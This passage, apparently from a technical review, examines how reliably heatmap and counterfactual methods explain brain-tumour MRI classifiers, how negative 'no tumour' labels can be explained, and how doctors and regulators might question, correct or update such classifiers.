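To measure faithfulness, we need a task in which the classifier can get its information from only one place. Siegel and colleagues built such tasks from about 45,000 unaltered brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers.

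For one group of tasks, the researchers trained networks to predict a measurement of a single brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain. The sizes of brain structures tend to vary together, so a network could normally estimate one from the others. The researchers therefore corrected the measurements statistically until each was specific to its own structure. When they checked this by removing the structure from the images, the networks' predictions became almost worthless. The networks had no other source of information, so any heat outside the structure had to be an error by the explanation method.

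They then made the tasks harder. They created "artificial diseases" by combining measurements from several separate regions into a yes-or-no label, much as a real disease can affect different parts of the brain at once. In another task, the network predicted the total amount of white matter hyperintensities, bright patches associated with stroke and dementia. These patches vary in number and location between patients, so this task is the most like finding a tumour.

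Siegel and colleagues measured what share of each method's heatmap fell inside the correct region, how often the method identified that region, and how often it marked unrelated ones. Grad-CAM often missed the correct region, even for a single structure, and its maps were usually vague or misplaced. It also did badly on the bright patches. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network layer by layer, gave sharper maps, but they spread far beyond the correct region. A doctor could easily mistake such a pattern for a disease that affects much of the brain.

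SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. It makes many copies of the scan with random noise added, calculates how strongly the output depends on every pixel in each copy, and averages the results. Zeineldin and colleagues had also preferred it, but they judged it by how its maps looked.

The order was reversed on everyday photographs, where Grad-CAM and LRP did well and SmoothGrad did worse. This is the best evidence so far that a tool's success with photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans.

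It also affects how to read *MRxaI*, which uses Grad-CAM as its gold standard. The preprint bases that choice partly on a comparison of white-box tools on chest X-rays, where Grad-CAM ranked first but struggled with small or irregular abnormalities. If Grad-CAM is unreliable on brain scans, matching it is weak evidence that an explanation is good. But the work by Siegel and colleagues isn't directly comparable with *MRxaI*, because it used three-dimensional networks and mostly subtle anatomical differences. The gliomas in *MRxaI* were often bright areas on two-dimensional slices, which should be easier to locate.

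The methods that Siegel and colleagues single out all need access to the model's internals, so a hospital could not use SmoothGrad on a closed commercial product. Running ReX on the same tasks would be a better test of its faithfulness than another comparison with tumour outlines.

### Sixteen methods on one glioma classifier

Jin and colleagues tested how faithful 16 heatmap methods were to a classifier that labelled gliomas as lower-grade or high-grade from four MRI sequences. The classifier was right about 88% of the time. The methods were Grad-CAM, nine others based on gradients and six that alter the input, including LIME and KernelSHAP.

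One of their tests asks whether a heatmap puts the four sequences in the right order of importance. The researchers added up the heat on each sequence and compared the resulting order with the order of the Shapley values, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of sequences that are in the same order on both lists, subtracts the pairs that are not, and divides by the total number of pairs. If the classifier relied on post-contrast T1, FLAIR, T2 and plain T1, in that order, but the heatmap swapped the first two, five of the six pairs would agree and one would not:

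tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A perfect match scores 1 and a completely reversed order scores −1.

Another test used artificial tumours generated by a second neural network, with round ones representing lower-grade gliomas and irregular ones representing high-grade gliomas. The tumour's shape always matched the correct label on the post-contrast images, but only sometimes on FLAIR. The post-contrast images were therefore the better basis for predicting the label, and a classifier trained on this data reached about 96% accuracy. A faithful heatmap should then concentrate on the tumour in the post-contrast images.

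All 16 methods, including SmoothGrad, fell short of the clinical requirements. This need not contradict Siegel and colleagues, whose tasks test only whether the heat is in the right part of the brain. Jin's requirements also include the right balance between sequences and a visible difference between correct and incorrect labels, so a method could do well on Siegel's tasks and still fail to meet Jin's.

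### What happens when the network is random or the tool runs twice

A quick way to catch an unfaithful heatmap method is to replace the network's trained numbers with random ones and make the heatmap again. This erases what the network learned about disease, so the heatmap should change. If it hardly changes, the method is probably responding to edges in the image. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied this test to eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays, and several failed. According to *MRxaI*, they also found that none of the methods located abnormalities as well as networks trained to outline them.

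Masking tools such as ReX have an advantage in this test because they build their maps from the classifier's outputs. But RISE, which is also a masking tool, tends to mark the front of the head, which shows that masking can add a pattern that doesn't come from the classifier. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can change when the network changes and still misrepresent what the network used.

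A faithful tool should also give much the same explanation each time it runs on the same scan, but LIME often doesn't. In a study of cognitive decline covered by *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, LIME's results were frequently unstable from one run to the next. *MRxaI* cites work on tissue images in which LIME gave different explanations even with the same random seed, the number that is supposed to make a random process repeatable.

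Grad-CAM involves no random choices, but *MRxaI* cites evidence that it can produce very different maps for two images that look identical to a person and get the same label. ReX's explanations could also vary between runs because it cuts images at random. *MRxaI* used a single random seed for its comparison, so its scores don't show how much ReX's explanations would vary.

### When the tools disagree

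Different tools often mark different parts of the same image. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, measured this on mammograms, using a network that other researchers had designed for brain tumours. The network labelled 54 of the 56 test images correctly. For each image, they took the pixels in LIME's six most important segments and the same number of top-ranked pixels from RISE and SHAP. Any two tools shared only 20% to 30% of these pixels on average, and all three shared fewer than 10%.

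Two radiologists also scored, from 0 to 3, how well the explanations of ten mammograms agreed with their own view, and neither gave any explanation a 3. These scores measure plausibility, and the sample is very small, but the disagreement between the tools doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the images.

Two tools can disagree about the same model and both be correct. If either of two lesions is enough for the label, one tool may mark the left lesion and the other the right. Their rankings can also differ because the tools measure somewhat different things. *MRxaI* therefore goes too far when it argues that such conflicts can only be artefacts of the tools because the tools are all explaining the same model.

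Some contradictions can't be explained in this way. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's age from their brain scans, then compared its heatmaps for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. According to LRP, the network relied more on the brain's fluid-filled cavities in patients than in healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad it relied on them less. They conclude that these results can't both be true, and that nobody could tell from the maps which was right.

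When two tools mark different areas of a tumour scan, a hospital can at least test each area by giving the classifier that area alone, then the full scan with that area masked. If each area alone produces "tumour", each is sufficient for the label, and the radiologist should look at both. If an area doesn't produce the label alone and masking it doesn't change the label, there is little reason to think the classifier relied on it.

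## How can a classifier explain that it found no tumour?

Masking can reveal the cause of a "tumour" label because hiding the right part of the scan makes the label disappear. Masking seldom removes a "no tumour" label, because a classifier that gives this label to a healthy slice will normally give it again when half or all of the slice is black. Doctors still need an explanation for "no tumour" labels, since the classifier sometimes misses a tumour.

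### Why a heatmap has nothing to mark

In ReX's first round on a healthy slice, all 14 partly masked copies would normally get the label "no tumour", so the four rectangles have equal responsibility and ReX stops subdividing them. The sufficient explanation is empty because a blank image already gets this label. There is no complete explanation, because masking it would have to change the label to "tumour", and no part of the slice has that effect.

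Under Halpern's definition, a cause is something whose change would have prevented the outcome. If the causal model only allows pixels to be blacked out, and this never produces the label "tumour", then "no tumour" has no cause. The model must also allow other pixel values, including the brightness of a tumour. Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* allows them, because its variables stand for the colour and intensity of each pixel.

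Most tools will draw a heatmap even for a healthy scan, since they can always produce some ranking of the pixels. Chockler and Halpern see no obvious basis for a ranking here, because a brain tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, which makes every pixel equally important to the negative classification. The heatmap could also mislead, since a red patch might mark the tissue that did most to produce "no tumour", but a doctor used to heatmaps of tumours would probably read it as nearly the opposite, the most suspicious spot.

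*What is Missing?*, a 2026 paper, found that parts of image networks commonly become more active because a certain feature is absent. Heatmap methods generally look for the pixels that contribute most to an output, so they assume the relevant information is in the image. If the score for "no tumour" rose because nothing in the slice resembled swelling, the heatmap would have no particular pixels to colour.

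In 2018, *Explanations Based on the Missing* had already proposed that an explanation should give both what must be present for a classification and what must be absent. A handwritten 3, for example, is a 3 partly because no strokes close its left side and turn it into an 8. There are only a few ways to turn a 3 into another digit, but for a healthy brain, the list of absent things would include every possible tumour in every possible place.

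A different kind of classifier avoids the problem. AuntMinnie's *Explainable AI model finds breast tumors on MRI* describes a model that first maps how anomalous each pixel is and then labels the scan according to the map's average value. Because the label comes from the map, low values everywhere are the reason for a negative label. But a hospital can't add this method to a classifier it already owns, and a small tumour may barely change the average. In a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, a spot of 100 pixels with the highest possible value of 1 raises the average by only about 0.0015.

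### One definition for "tumour" and "no tumour"

Chockler and Halpern argue that "no tumour" doesn't need a definition of its own. They use Halpern's definition of a partial explanation, which depends on a set of images, K, and on how probable each image in K is. Let X be some of the pixels in the patient's scan and x their values. X = x is a partial explanation of "no tumour" with goodness (α, β) if

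β ≤ Pr(setting X to x gives "no tumour")

α ≤ Pr(X = x includes part of an actual cause of the label, given X = x and the label "no tumour")

and no smaller part of X meets both conditions. The values and the label must also occur together in at least one image in K.

β describes how reliably these pixels produce the label. To measure it, we could take the images in K one at a time, overwrite the pixels in X with the patient's values, and count how often the classifier outputs "no tumour". α describes how often the pixels make a difference. Among the images that already have these values and this label, we would count those in which changing some of the pixels in X, perhaps along with others, would produce "tumour", with no change to spare.

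A radiologist defending a negative finding might similarly say that certain pixels can't be part of a tumour, which corresponds to β, and describe how those pixels would have to look if there were one, which corresponds to α.

The definition also works for a broken classifier that labels every image "no tumour". Any set of pixels then has a β of 1, but α is always 0 because no change would produce "tumour". The label therefore has no explanation in terms of the scan, which is right because the classifier ignores the scan.

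### Rare events and the choice of scans

Because tumours are rare, a single pixel can score well as an explanation of "no tumour", even though nobody would accept one pixel as a reason to believe that a brain is healthy. Chockler and Halpern imagine a pixel that is part of the explanation for "tumour" in somebody else's scan and has a different value in the patient's healthy scan. If K represents the general population, both α and β are high for this pixel as an explanation of "no tumour". β is high because nearly every image gets "no tumour" whatever the pixel's value is. α is high because changing the pixel, together with the others that made up the other person's tumour, would typically produce "tumour".

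Their remedy is for K to represent patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and for α and β both to be very close to 1.

For example, suppose tumours occur at only four sites in the brain, no patient has more than one, and the classifier is always right. Among patients suspected of having a tumour, 25% have one: 12% at site A, 8% at B, 4% at C and 1% at D. In the general population, 1% have a tumour, divided among the sites in the same proportions. Setting all the pixels at a site to healthy values removes any tumour there.

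| Sites set to the patient's healthy values | β among suspected patients | β in the general population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9900 |
| A | 0.87 | 0.9948 |
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.9980 |
| A, B and C | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

If we require a β of 0.99, a single pixel is enough to explain "no tumour" in the general population, because at least 99% of those images have that label. Among suspected patients, the explanation has to cover sites A, B and C. The classifier and the scan are the same, and only the set of images has changed.

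Chockler and Halpern also suggest lowering β so that the explanation concentrates on the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist would. This conflicts with requiring a β close to 1. With a required β of 0.85, the shortest explanation in the example covers only site A. It is easier to read, but it leaves out the other three sites, where more than half of the tumours in suspected patients are found.

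Another option is to restrict K to images in which every unsuspicious region is white or some other neutral colour. The explanation then has to account only for the remaining regions. If sites C and D are blank in every image, healthy tissue at A and B gives a β of 1. That certainty depends entirely on the decision to leave out C and D, so a doctor would need to know who made the decision and why. Such a choice can be harmless outside medicine. In Chockler and Halpern's example, an explanation of why a seascape contains no cats can ignore the sea.

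Calculating these explanations is much harder than defining them. The probabilities are defined over all the images in K, and without a ranking of the pixels, a tool has no obvious order in which to build an explanation. Chockler and Halpern expect medical knowledge to make the task more manageable.

### A net too fine for a tumour

Chockler and Halpern suggest that if we know from medicine the size of the smallest tumour that matters, we can explain a "no tumour" label with a "net" of pixels. None of these pixels can be part of a tumour, and they are spaced so closely that no tumour of that size or larger fits between them.

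In two dimensions, place the points on a square grid with spacing *s*. The roomiest position for a disc is the middle of a square, as far as possible from all four corners. The distance from there to each corner is half the diagonal, or *s*/√2, so the largest disc that fits between the points has a diameter of

2 × *s*/√2 = *s*√2 ≈ 1.41*s*

To rule out a disc 10 mm across, the spacing must therefore be less than 10/1.41, or about 7 mm. *Explaining Image Classifiers* requires only that the distance between neighbouring pixels be smaller than the smallest tumour. A spacing of 9 mm would meet that condition along the rows and columns, but a disc 12.7 mm across would still fit between the points. The condition is correct if diagonal pixels also count as neighbours.

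A slice through the widest part of a brain covers very roughly 19,000 square millimetres, so a net with points 7 mm apart would need about 390 of them. If each pixel is a millimetre wide, those points make up 2% of the brain in the slice. A doctor could take in the picture at a glance, but it would look much the same for every healthy patient.

A scan is a stack of slices, and a slice may not pass through the middle of a tumour. Suppose the slices are 5 mm apart and the tumour is a ball 10 mm across. At least one slice passes within 2.5 mm of the centre. The tumour's outline there is a disc at least 8.7 mm across, so the spacing within each slice has to be below about 6.1 mm.

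The argument holds only for tumours above a minimum size, so smaller ones can be missed. The tumour must also be compact, because a strip of abnormal tissue 5 mm wide and 40 mm long could run between two rows of points without touching either. Finally, every pixel inside the tumour must look different from healthy tissue. Diffuse tumours, including many gliomas, do not meet the last two conditions. Their cells spread among healthy ones without a clear border, and some of the tissue they have invaded can look normal on the scan, so a net point could lie inside such a tumour and still pass as healthy.

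Even for a compact tumour, the net is better evidence about the patient's brain than about the classifier. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue every 7 mm can conclude that no 10 mm tumour is present. But by definition, the net explains the classifier's output only if copying its pixels into other images also produces "no tumour". In an image with a large tumour, this would put a few dark dots on a bright mass, and a classifier might well still output "tumour". The net would then not be an explanation, however convincing it looks to a doctor. Using small patches of healthy tissue instead of single pixels would help, but we would have to test the classifier to find out how large they need to be.

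### A template prepared in advance

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) defines explanations of absence and presents an algorithm for producing them. The paper's tool, nito, is for solid tumours, which form a distinct mass. According to ReX's documentation, the algorithm uses ReX explanations.

Before any patient's scan arrives, nito does all the heavy computation, preparing an explanation template from the classifier and a dataset. When the classifier later labels a scan "no tumour", nito only projects the template onto that scan. Like ReX, nito is a black-box tool.

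Projecting a template is attractive for triage because it takes very little time and most scans get a negative label. The template can show healthy-looking tissue in places where tumours have to be ruled out. But because it is made before anyone has seen the patient's scan, it cannot adapt to an odd bright patch in that brain, which is what a radiologist would want to discuss. It also depends on the dataset used to make it, so if few of the tumours in the dataset were near the brainstem, the template might give little information about that area. The hospital would have to prepare a new template whenever the maker updated the classifier.

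Kelly, Chockler and Blake tried nito on several medical datasets to demonstrate its use for solid tumours. They also discuss how the implementation differs from the theory and what complications solid tumours bring. All three later took part in the work on altered scans described below, where they are more sceptical. They accept that sufficient and complete explanations can apply to negative labels, but consider them less insightful there, because such explanations rely on masking to find a tumour and the classifier has found none.

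### An altered scan with the opposite label

A counterfactual image is a copy of the scan, altered so that the classifier gives it a different label. For a healthy scan, it shows what would have had to look different for the label to be "tumour". People often ask for explanations of this kind. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what a successful application would have looked like.

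Counterfactual images fit Halpern's definition of a cause well. If changing the pixels in one small area turns "no tumour" into "tumour", then the original values of those pixels, or of some of them, are an actual cause of "no tumour". The image therefore shows the doctor one place where healthy tissue affected the label, but not that this tissue was enough for the label, which is the part of an explanation that β measures.

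Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues construct these images without a second neural network. In advance, ReX computes an explanation for each positively classified image in a reference set, such as the training data, and the tool stores the results. For a new scan with a negative label, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Find the positive image that is closest to the new scan. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared brightness differences over all pixels.
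2. Look up the stored explanation of that image and list the brightness values of its pixels, in order and without duplicates.
3. Find the centre of the explanation and place a small rectangle at the same position on the new scan.
4. Shift the pixels under the rectangle towards the nearest values on the list and run the classifier. If the label is still "no tumour", shift them further and try again, as long as the altered scan stays within a set distance of the original.
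5. If no shift works, repeat step 4 with a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes to "tumour", smooth the outline of the altered area and return the image. If every rectangle fails, return nothing.

Suppose the tissue under the rectangle has a brightness of about 90, and the stored explanation contains the values 120, 150 and 180. The algorithm would try 120, then 150, then 180, and only then enlarge the rectangle. It therefore tries strong changes to a few pixels before faint changes to many. The number of classifier runs grows with the number of rectangles times the number of stored values. The same scan always gives the same result.

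These steps limit what a doctor can learn from the picture. The position comes from another patient's scan, so it may not be the most suspicious place in this one, although the user can choose the position instead. The algorithm also transfers only brightness values. Sorting them and removing duplicates discards the shape and texture of the other patient's tumour, so the result is just a bright patch. If ReX's stored explanation was an eyeball instead of a tumour, the patch will have the eyeball's brightness.

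### The test on 560 brain slices

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on glioma slices from the 110-patient collection used in *MRxaI*, with the same type of classifier. They included all 560 slices that the classifier had labelled "no tumour", even those on which it had missed a tumour, because a clinician asking for an explanation wouldn't yet know which labels were wrong.

The researchers compared their method with two that generate images. GANterfactual uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another classifies images as real or generated. MoPaDi uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. They trained both on the same data with default settings. They also tried pasting the nearest positive image's explanation onto the scan.

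An altered slice counted as a success if it changed the classifier's label and stayed within a given distance of the original. The comparison used several measures of distance, including one based on SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. With limits of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for the SSIM-based measure, the version of the method using complete explanations succeeded on 85% of the slices, or about 476. It did better than every other method at these short distances.

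MoPaDi also changed labels, but its images were much further from the originals. GANterfactual changed the label for most slices by altering them drastically. On two simpler measures, which add up the differences in brightness, each of its images was further from its original than 99% of pairs of slices in the dataset are from each other. Its images were also very similar to one another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut of its own and was turning every slice into nearly the same image.

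The advantage was smaller on photographs of skin lesions, the other dataset in the study. The version with complete explanations succeeded on 67% of 277 images with an LPIPS limit of 0.48. With looser limits, both generative methods succeeded on more images than it did, as did pasting in a complete explanation, though pasting sometimes replaced the whole lesion.

These results support the claim that the method makes small changes, but the comparison favours it. Its search starts with the smallest changes, while the generative methods are designed to produce a realistic image, which may require altering a lot of tissue. MoPaDi was designed for pathology, and its default settings may not suit a small set of MRI slices. The success rate also combines correct labels with missed tumours, so it doesn't show whether the misses needed smaller changes. If they did, the size of the change could serve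 as a warning of a missed tumour.

No clinician has yet tested the images. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues have left it to future work to find out whether clinicians find them useful for auditing a classifier. Using the images to reassure a doctor about a single patient would need separate evidence.

### Realistic images from a second network

Murtaza criticises methods that look for the smallest change because the altered images are implausible. Radiologists learn to read scans by looking at real anatomy, which a bright rectangle with smoothed edges doesn't resemble. A realistic counterfactual lets the radiologist compare "how a scan looks" with "what it should look like", and the difference marks the abnormality.

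Murtaza's method uses a GAN with a cycle-consistency rule. One generator changes images from the first class to the second, another changes them back, and training penalises differences between the result and the original. This discourages unnecessary changes, and the training doesn't need paired scans of the same patient with and without the disease. Murtaza reports good results on synthetic images, tuberculosis images and BraTS, a public collection of brain-tumour scans.

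That argument is strongest for a "tumour" label. A scan with a tumour has roughly one healthy counterpart, the same brain without the tumour, but a healthy scan has countless counterparts with a tumour, which may be large or small and in any lobe. Murtaza notes that a generator with many possible targets can produce irrelevant counterfactuals. To explain a "no tumour" label, the generator would have to add a particular tumour, and the doctor couldn't know why it added that one.

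A realistic tumour would also make it hard to tell what the classifier responded to, because the tumour may come with swelling and a displaced fluid-filled cavity, and any of these could have changed the label. The image may also reflect the generator more than the classifier, as Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues warn, and the nearly identical pictures from GANterfactual show that the risk is real. A doctor who saw only one of those pictures might have taken it for a finding about the patient's scan. Someone could also mistake a realistic tumour in an image of the patient's own brain for a prediction about the patient.

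Altering the image with real tissue may be a good compromise. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, a method that modifies patches of tissue in microscope slides and reruns the classifier. HIPPO showed that models that detect the spread of breast cancer may overlook small tumours and that tissue without a tumour can mislead them.

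A similar test could explain a "no tumour" label on a brain scan more usefully. Developers could insert images of real tumours of decreasing size at each point on a grid and record the smallest one that changes the label there. A doctor would learn, for example, that the classifier would have flagged an 8 mm tumour almost anywhere in this brain but only a 20 mm one near the skull. The edges of the inserted tissue could distort the results, and the results wouldn't cover kinds of tumour that the developers didn't insert. The test would still be directly relevant to the doctor's worry about a missed tumour, because it measures what the classifier can detect in this patient's scan.

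### How a small edit differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is often invisible to people. Researchers have found such changes for a wide range of neural networks, so a doctor learns very little about a particular scan from knowing that a small edit can change its label from "no tumour" to "tumour".

A counterfactual image and an adversarial example can be mathematically the same. Both are images *x*′ close to the original *x* that the classifier labels differently. An attacker usually searches for any pattern that changes the label, even a meaningless one. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues instead confine the change to one area and use only brightness values that helped to produce "tumour" in another image. A doctor can see the patch and trace its values to a stored explanation.

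This makes the edit easier to interpret but doesn't guarantee that it has any medical meaning. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues accept this, and say their method should expose classifiers whose label changes after a small edit that looks nothing like disease. That is a good answer for an auditor, because a classifier has a problem if a faint grey rectangle is enough for it to output "tumour", whatever we call the image. The answer is less helpful to a doctor who wants to know why one patient's scan was labelled "no tumour", because the image may show only that the classifier is fragile.

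The evaluation measures whether the label changed and how close the image stayed to the original, and an adversarial example could do well on both. Control edits would help to distinguish an adversarial example from a genuine explanation. One is to replace the patch with random noise that changes the image by the same distance. If the noise also produces "tumour", the brightness values from the stored explanation had no special role. Another is to put the patch in the empty background outside the head, where a tumour is impossible. If the label changes there too, the classifier is responding to a bright patch wherever it lies. If only tumour-like brightness inside the brain changes the label, the edit is much better evidence that the classifier would have responded to a tumour in that place.

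## Can a doctor question the classifier and correct it?

Hana Chockler wants doctors to be able to challenge the software's classifications. In the version Chen describes, the system supports a "no tumour" label with a net of healthy tissue, and a physician who disagrees can tell it to check a suspicious area more closely. Chen's account of this exchange is one sentence long and reports no test of it.

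### How much of the dialogue exists

Some parts of a system that a doctor could question and correct exist as software. ReX can explain a "tumour" label, and nito, by Kelly and colleagues, can explain a "no tumour" label. A third program, by Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, can alter a scan at a place the user chooses. Researchers have run all three on medical images, but no doctor disputed a label and got a response in those tests.

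The meaning of "check more closely" is also unclear. A trained classifier normally gives the same score each time it runs on the same slice, so the doctor has to give it a different image to get new information. The tool could enlarge the suspicious area, but the classifier was trained only on whole slices. The tool could also mask everything else, which shows whether that area is enough for "tumour" on a blank background. Or it could alter the area slightly and leave the rest of the scan unchanged, which seems closest to what a doctor would want to know.

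*Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) proposes a system that does its own checking, using a vision-language model (a program that takes in images and text together and produces text). The system keeps a list of current hypotheses, looks for evidence in the image and updates the list, recording each step in writing. A doctor could dispute a single step in that record, but a hospital would have to replace its existing classifier with this system.

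In triage, the doctor also can't dispute a "no tumour" label until they open the scan, and by then the patient may already have waited two days.

### Questioning one missed tumour

Suppose a patient has had a seizure, and her scan shows a faint patch 12 mm across in the left temporal lobe. The patch is a tumour, but nobody knows that yet. The classifier gives the slice a score of 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so it labels the slice "no tumour". The radiologist finds the patch suspicious and draws a box around it.

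The tool first replaces the patch with healthy-looking tissue. If the score drops from 0.06 to 0.02, the classifier was responding to the patch, but too weakly to change the label. If the score stays at 0.06, the patch probably had no effect.

Next, the tool brightens the patch in small steps until the label changes to "tumour". As a control, it then does the same in the matching area of the right temporal lobe, which looks normal. Some products may give the hospital only the label and not the score, in which case only these two runs are available.

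| Brightening needed in the marked area | Brightening needed on the other side | What the radiologist can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | Strong | The patch already looks to the classifier somewhat like a tumour, and the label is close to changing |
| Slight | Slight | The whole slice is close to the threshold, and the patch may have no special role |
| Strong | Strong | The classifier would probably overlook a faint tumour in either place |
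| No amount is enough | No amount is enough | The label is little evidence about either place |

None of these results shows that the patient has a tumour. In the first row, an old stroke or inflammation could have brought the patch just as close to the threshold. Someone also chose the threshold. If the scores match the real frequency of tumours, 91 of every 100 scans that score 0.09 contain no tumour, even though a tiny edit might change the label on any of them.

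A changed label is also common, as Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues showed in a test on brain slices. A radiologist who keeps marking areas and trying stronger edits will probably get "tumour" eventually, so the tool should fix the size of the edits in advance and always show the control.

The last two rows may be the most useful to a doctor, because they show how little the label should change the doctor's mind about that spot. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that the patch is a tumour. If the classifier detects 90% of such tumours and raises a false alarm on 10% of scans without one, a "no tumour" label should lower that chance to about 1.2%. If it detects only 20% of tumours as faint as this one, the chance falls only to 9%, so the radiologist has learned almost nothing from the label. A couple of edited images aren't enough to estimate these percentages, but a test with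 many inserted tumours could be.

Whatever the tool shows, the radiologist still has to assess the suspicious patch. The sensible next step is probably a post-contrast sequence or a comparison with an earlier scan, even if the label stays the same.

### Overruling the label

The simplest correction is for the radiologist to ignore the classifier and report a suspected tumour, so that the patient gets further tests. This corrects the one case but doesn't change the classifier, so the next patient with a similar patch will get the same wrong label.

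A hospital can look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes by keeping a record of the labels its doctors overrule. For example, if most of the missed tumours lie near the base of the skull, the hospital can warn its radiologists and report the pattern to the classifier's maker. Someone should check the record against later scans or tissue samples, since the doctor who overruled the classifier may have been wrong. The record will also leave out every tumour that both the classifier and the doctor missed.

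### Editing an outline

With segmentation software, a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour directly. *XAI-MRI* (Farhan, Khalid and Manzoor, 2025) describes a web interface where a specialist uploads a scan, looks at the outline and a Grad-CAM heatmap, redraws the border where it is wrong and adds notes. The model can then be trained further on the corrected outlines.

The outlines may need a lot of correction. Farhan and colleagues report a Dice coefficient of 97.73% but a mean intersection over union (IoU) of only 60.08%. IoU is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. For any single pair of outlines, the two measures are linked:

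IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice)

A Dice coefficient of 0.977 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.96, so the reported IoU of 0.60 must come from a different way of averaging. Most likely, the Dice figure includes the large, easily segmented background, while the IoU gives equal weight to the small parts of the tumour. If so, the IoU is a better guide to how much a doctor would have to redraw.

Farhan and colleagues write that feedback from clinics makes the model more accurate over time, but they did not test this. The interface exists, but learning from corrections is still only planned. They trained and tested the model on data from 369 patients in the public BraTS collection and left work with physicians for the future.

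### Retraining the network to use the tumour

An outline can also help to correct a classifier, because it shows which part of the scan the network should have used. Šefčík and Benesova tried this in *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (2021), with a network that labelled gliomas as low-grade or high-grade. The network's accuracy seemed reasonable, but their explanations showed that it relied on areas outside the tumour.

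They changed the penalty that the network tries to reduce during training. Normally, this penalty (the loss) depends only on how wrong the label is. Šefčík and Benesova also ran the heatmap method LRP at each training step and calculated how much of its heat fell inside the tumour's outline:

tumour share = heat inside the tumour / (heat inside the tumour + heat in the rest of the brain)

new loss = ordinary loss / tumour share

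If the ordinary loss is 0.5 and a quarter of the heat is in the tumour, the new loss is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Raising that share to half would reduce the new loss to 1, even if the network labelled the scan no better. Networks were also trained with the tumour share squared and cubed, to penalise heat outside the tumour more strongly.

| Training | Accuracy | Tumour share, low-grade | Tumour share, high-grade |
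|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Divided by the tumour share | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Divided by its square | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Divided by its cube | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The mildest version improved accuracy by seven points. The stronger versions moved far more of the heat into the tumour but barely changed accuracy. When Šefčík and Benesova applied the mild version to another group's network, the network learned faster at first but ended with about the same accuracy as it did without it. It seems that a network can be trained to focus more on the tumour without getting much better at grading it.

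It is also unclear how much retraining changed what the networks rely on. LRP supplied both the training target and the measure of success, so a network could improve its score by producing better-looking LRP maps without relying more on the tumour. In Siegel and colleagues' tests, LRP's highlighting also spread far beyond the correct region. A fairer check would be to mask the tumour before and after retraining and see whether the label depends on it more after retraining.

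The method doesn't transfer directly to the labels "tumour" and "no tumour". A healthy slice has no outline, so its tumour share is 0 and the formula divides by 0. Developers could apply the new loss only to slices with a tumour, but then nothing would guide the network on healthy ones. The loss also discourages the network from using real signs outside the tumour, such as a fluid-filled cavity that the tumour has pushed out of shape. It may not correct a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as a difference between scanners. More varied training scans are a better remedy for that kind of shortcut.

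### Why a medical device can't learn from every correction

Regulators and hospitals have evidence only about the version of the classifier that the maker tested. Retraining it each time a doctor overruled it would produce a different version, and a change that fixes one patient's scan can introduce errors on others.

The corrections would also be lopsided. The imaginary classifier from the first section raised 990 false alarms and missed 10 tumours in 10,000 scans, so even a complete record of its errors would hold 99 false alarms for each miss. Retraining on that record could easily make it output "no tumour" more often. Suppose its specificity rose from 90% to 95% while its sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%. It would raise 495 fewer false alarms and miss five more tumours. Overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 94.9%, so a maker who checked only accuracy would think the update had worked.

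In the United States, a maker generally needs a new clearance before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission for each one.

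For a tumour classifier, such a plan might let the maker collect confirmed corrections from many hospitals, retrain twice a year and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a test set not used in training. The FDA expects the changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for better tumour detection would not let the maker add a label for strokes. The plan belongs to the maker, and a hospital that retrained the classifier on its own could take on a maker's legal duties.

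The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that go on learning after sale. Changes that the maker set out at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment. Farhan and colleagues imagine corrections from many clinics feeding into training. A classifier updated this way would probably need a plan of this kind before anyone could sell it for clinical use.

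### Reasons in words

A doctor can dispute a sentence more precisely than a heatmap. If the system gives "no ring of contrast" as a reason but the scan shows one, the radiologist can point to it.

One design makes this kind of correction part of the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of clinical signs and then calculates the label from those scores alone. Suppose it scores a ring of contrast at 0.2, swelling at 0.9 and a shifted midline at 0.1, and outputs "tumour" if this total is above 0:

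4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 − 3 = −0.1

The classifier labels the scan "no tumour", but the radiologist sees a ring and changes the score for "ring" from 0.2 to 1. The total rises to 3.1 and the label changes to "tumour", with no retraining. However, the classifier's score for "ring" may depend on something other than a ring. Experts also have to label the signs in the training scans. Some developers save that work by having a language model list the signs, but the list may leave out signs that matter or include ones that only happen to occur with the disease.

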